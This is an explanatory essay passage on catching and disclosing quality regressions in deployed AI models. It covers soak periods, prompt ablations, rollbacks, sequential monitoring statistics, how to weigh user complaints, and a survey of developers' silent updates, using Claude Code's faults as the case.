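A soak period is a minimum time that a change stays at one stage, even if every measure looks good. The company should base the soak period on whichever fault it worries about would take longest to appear. The bug in Claude Code appeared only after an hour of inactivity, so half an hour of traffic could not have shown it, even with a million users. Anthropic now promises soak periods, gradual rollouts and a broader set of evaluations for any change that might reduce intelligence.

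Neither would have been enough in 2025. The routing fault began at 0.8% of requests and became serious 24 days later, when Anthropic changed how it spread traffic. A model can still break after its rollout is finished, so the company also needs to release server changes in stages and keep running evaluations on the live system. Anthropic has promised to run such evaluations.

It has also promised that more of its staff will use exactly the same build of Claude Code as the public. Many had been using a version for testing new features, so they learned little about the product customers had. Some staff still have to try unreleased features, but the company shouldn't count that as testing the public version.

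For system prompts, Anthropic now runs ablations, removing one line at a time and repeating the evaluations. This is better than testing each line alone, because the length limit did its damage in combination with other changes to the prompt, and removing it while they stay in place measures what it adds. The method can miss a harm that either of two lines would cause on its own, because removing one leaves the other to cause it. It also takes many evaluations. To look for 3-point effects from 20 lines, a company would need about 1,500 questions for the full prompt and for each of the 20 shortened ones, or 31,500 answers in total. It has to repeat the work for each model, as Anthropic now plans to do, because a line written to shorten one model's answers can harm another model.

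Finally, the company has to be able to return to the old version quickly. The lower default effort lasted 34 days, the deletion of reasoning lasted 15 and the length limit lasted four. The lower effort setting lasted longest partly because it was a deliberate choice that its makers had reasons to defend. A rollback is easier to order if the company has written down in advance which results will trigger it. The company also doesn't need to know the cause of a problem before rolling back. Anthropic rolled back the change behind the token-ranking fault on Sonnet 4 in 2025 even though it could not reproduce the fault there. OpenAI had earlier withdrawn its GPT-4o update before it fully understood what had gone wrong.

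The company should then check that the rollback worked. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that a Reddit user found that the system prompt still contained the instructions to be brief after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user's workaround reportedly improved the output. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the support is weak because the workaround addressed five different problems at once.

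### Checking every day

A team watching a rollout will want to look at the results every morning. If it runs an ordinary 5% test on each day's new data and the versions are equally good, the chance of at least one false alarm in 14 days is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51, or 51%

Over a year, testing each day's data separately would produce about 18 false alarms on average. Testing all the data collected so far lowers the chance of a false alarm within 14 days to a little over 20%, because the tests overlap, but that is still at least four times the intended rate. Engineers who have investigated several false alarms may well ignore the next alarm.

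Sequential methods adjust for repeated checks. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which gives each of 14 daily tests a significance threshold of 0.36%. For tests on accumulating data, a less strict method flags a difference that exceeds about 2.6 standard errors on any day, instead of the usual 1.96. Another common method requires nearly 8 standard errors on the first day and about 2.1 on the last. That suits an experiment that should run to its end unless the result is overwhelming, but it is poor at catching harm early.

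These methods require the company to decide how many times it will look. To watch indefinitely, it can instead keep a running score. Suppose 2% of requests normally fail and the company wants to know if this rises to 3%. The score starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.03/0.02, or 1.5, and each success by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. The score is how many times more likely the results are at a 3% failure rate than at a 2% rate. If the rate is still 2%, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone looks. If the rate has risen to 3%, the score reaches 20 after about 1,400 requests on average.

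This guarantee assumes that requests fail independently and that the normal failure rate is 2%. On a live service, the rate varies with the time of day and the kind of work people are doing, so a version of the method that compares two random groups is safer.

An alarm's threshold should depend on what the alarm triggers. If it only makes an engineer read some logs, a loose threshold is fine. If it automatically withdraws the model, the threshold should be stricter, but not so strict that a serious fault can continue for a week.

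If no alarm goes off, that is a non-significant result and does not prove the candidate is safe. To move to the next stage, the candidate should therefore pass a non-inferiority test at a time fixed beforehand. Having several stages does not require a stricter threshold, just as having several guardrails does not, because the candidate must pass them all. This holds only if the candidate gets one attempt at each stage.

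### How far to trust complaints

Users found these faults first, but complaints after a release often turn out to be unfounded, as the blogger Willison (2025) noted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. The August 2025 post described an exception, in which Anthropic had just admitted that a change to its servers had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

When users complained about Claude 3 in 2024, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software (quoted by Willison). That was a good answer to the suspicion that Anthropic had secretly changed the model, but it would not have been enough in 2025, when the model files were fine but the software around them was faulty.

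Some invented numbers show how much a wave of complaints should count. Suppose one release in ten has a serious fault. Complaints surge after 80% of the faulty releases and 30% of the others, because people look for changes when they know there has been an update. After a surge, the chance of a fault is

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.23, or 23%

Most surges would be false alarms, but a 23% chance of a serious fault is well worth investigating.

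The content of complaints matters more than their number. Many people can say that a model feels less clever even when nothing has changed, but a Thai greeting in an English answer is hard to explain without a fault. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's log of the incident, credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs. Reports that include the conversation are especially useful when a company's privacy rules stop its engineers from reading most conversations.

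In spring 2026, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, according to InfoQ. An audit like this is better evidence than an impression because others can check the counts. But it compares different periods of work, so differences in the tasks could explain some of the shift. Anthropic's account also does not confirm every claim in the audit.

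Outside estimates of the damage also need careful reading. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that one security firm measured a 47% drop in code quality. Another found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. The first figure combines defects, security issues and completed tasks, but Nolan does not explain how. The second compares two models, so it does not measure how much Claude Code declined in March.

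Nolan also reports that Anthropic at first implied nothing was wrong and users were largely to blame. Many users felt deceived when the company later confirmed three faults. A company that has not yet found a fault should report what it has and has not checked, which commits it to less than saying nothing is wrong.

An investigation can also miss a fault. After complaints about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported on October 31 that the team had found no conclusive large issue, only shifts in behaviour and some smaller faults. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the developer johnzfitch, describes a fault that had been in Codex since October 1 and was not traced until January 2026. This is the developer's own account and does not establish that the fault caused the earlier complaints.

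A staged rollout makes complaints much more informative. If random groups use the old and new versions without knowing which they have, publicity affects both groups equally, so the company can compare their complaint rates. The comparison will still miss harm that users do not notice. One commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that someone working with Claude Code directly can see a bad step and correct it, while in an automated process the damage may surface only several tasks later.

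### What companies disclose about later changes

Customers can look for faults more effectively if they know what has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine AI developers and seven companies that host other developers' models tell the public. It defines a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects its behaviour without a matching public disclosure. The change can be to the model, a system prompt, a safety filter or the routing of requests.

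| Practice | Developers |
|---|---|
| Publish a changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Repeat safety evaluations on major releases | 6 of 9 |
| Document a version name that will stay fixed | 5 of 9 |
| Flag safety-relevant changes in release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Let outsiders confirm that the model they are using is the one evaluated | 0 of 9 |

Release notes usually cover new models and prices. Only three or four of the nine developers document changes in an existing version's behaviour (the paper gives both figures). The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for 19 months while the model behind it changed through ten documented releases.

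The scores are based on public evidence, so a developer may do more testing than its score reflects. One researcher assigned the scores and the other checked whether the evidence supported them, which is a weaker check than two independent ratings.

Five of Anthropic's six faults arose between releases and the sixth was a line in a prompt, so repeating safety tests on major releases would not have caught them. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that would cover smaller changes. A large shift in capability or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in answers to fixed prompts would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as the system prompt would require an entry in a public log within a set time.

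Under the third trigger, users would have learned about the length limit on Claude Code's answers. The trigger would have helped less with the deleted reasoning, because a log entry would have described what the engineers intended the code to do, and only a test of the running system can reveal an unintended change.

A customer can run such a test by regularly sending the same questions to a fixed version of the model, where one exists. Using a fixed version prevents an unannounced switch to a new model, but not server faults. Customers may also need permission, because the terms of six of the nine developers either ban benchmarking or restrict competitive uses so broadly that they might cover benchmarking.
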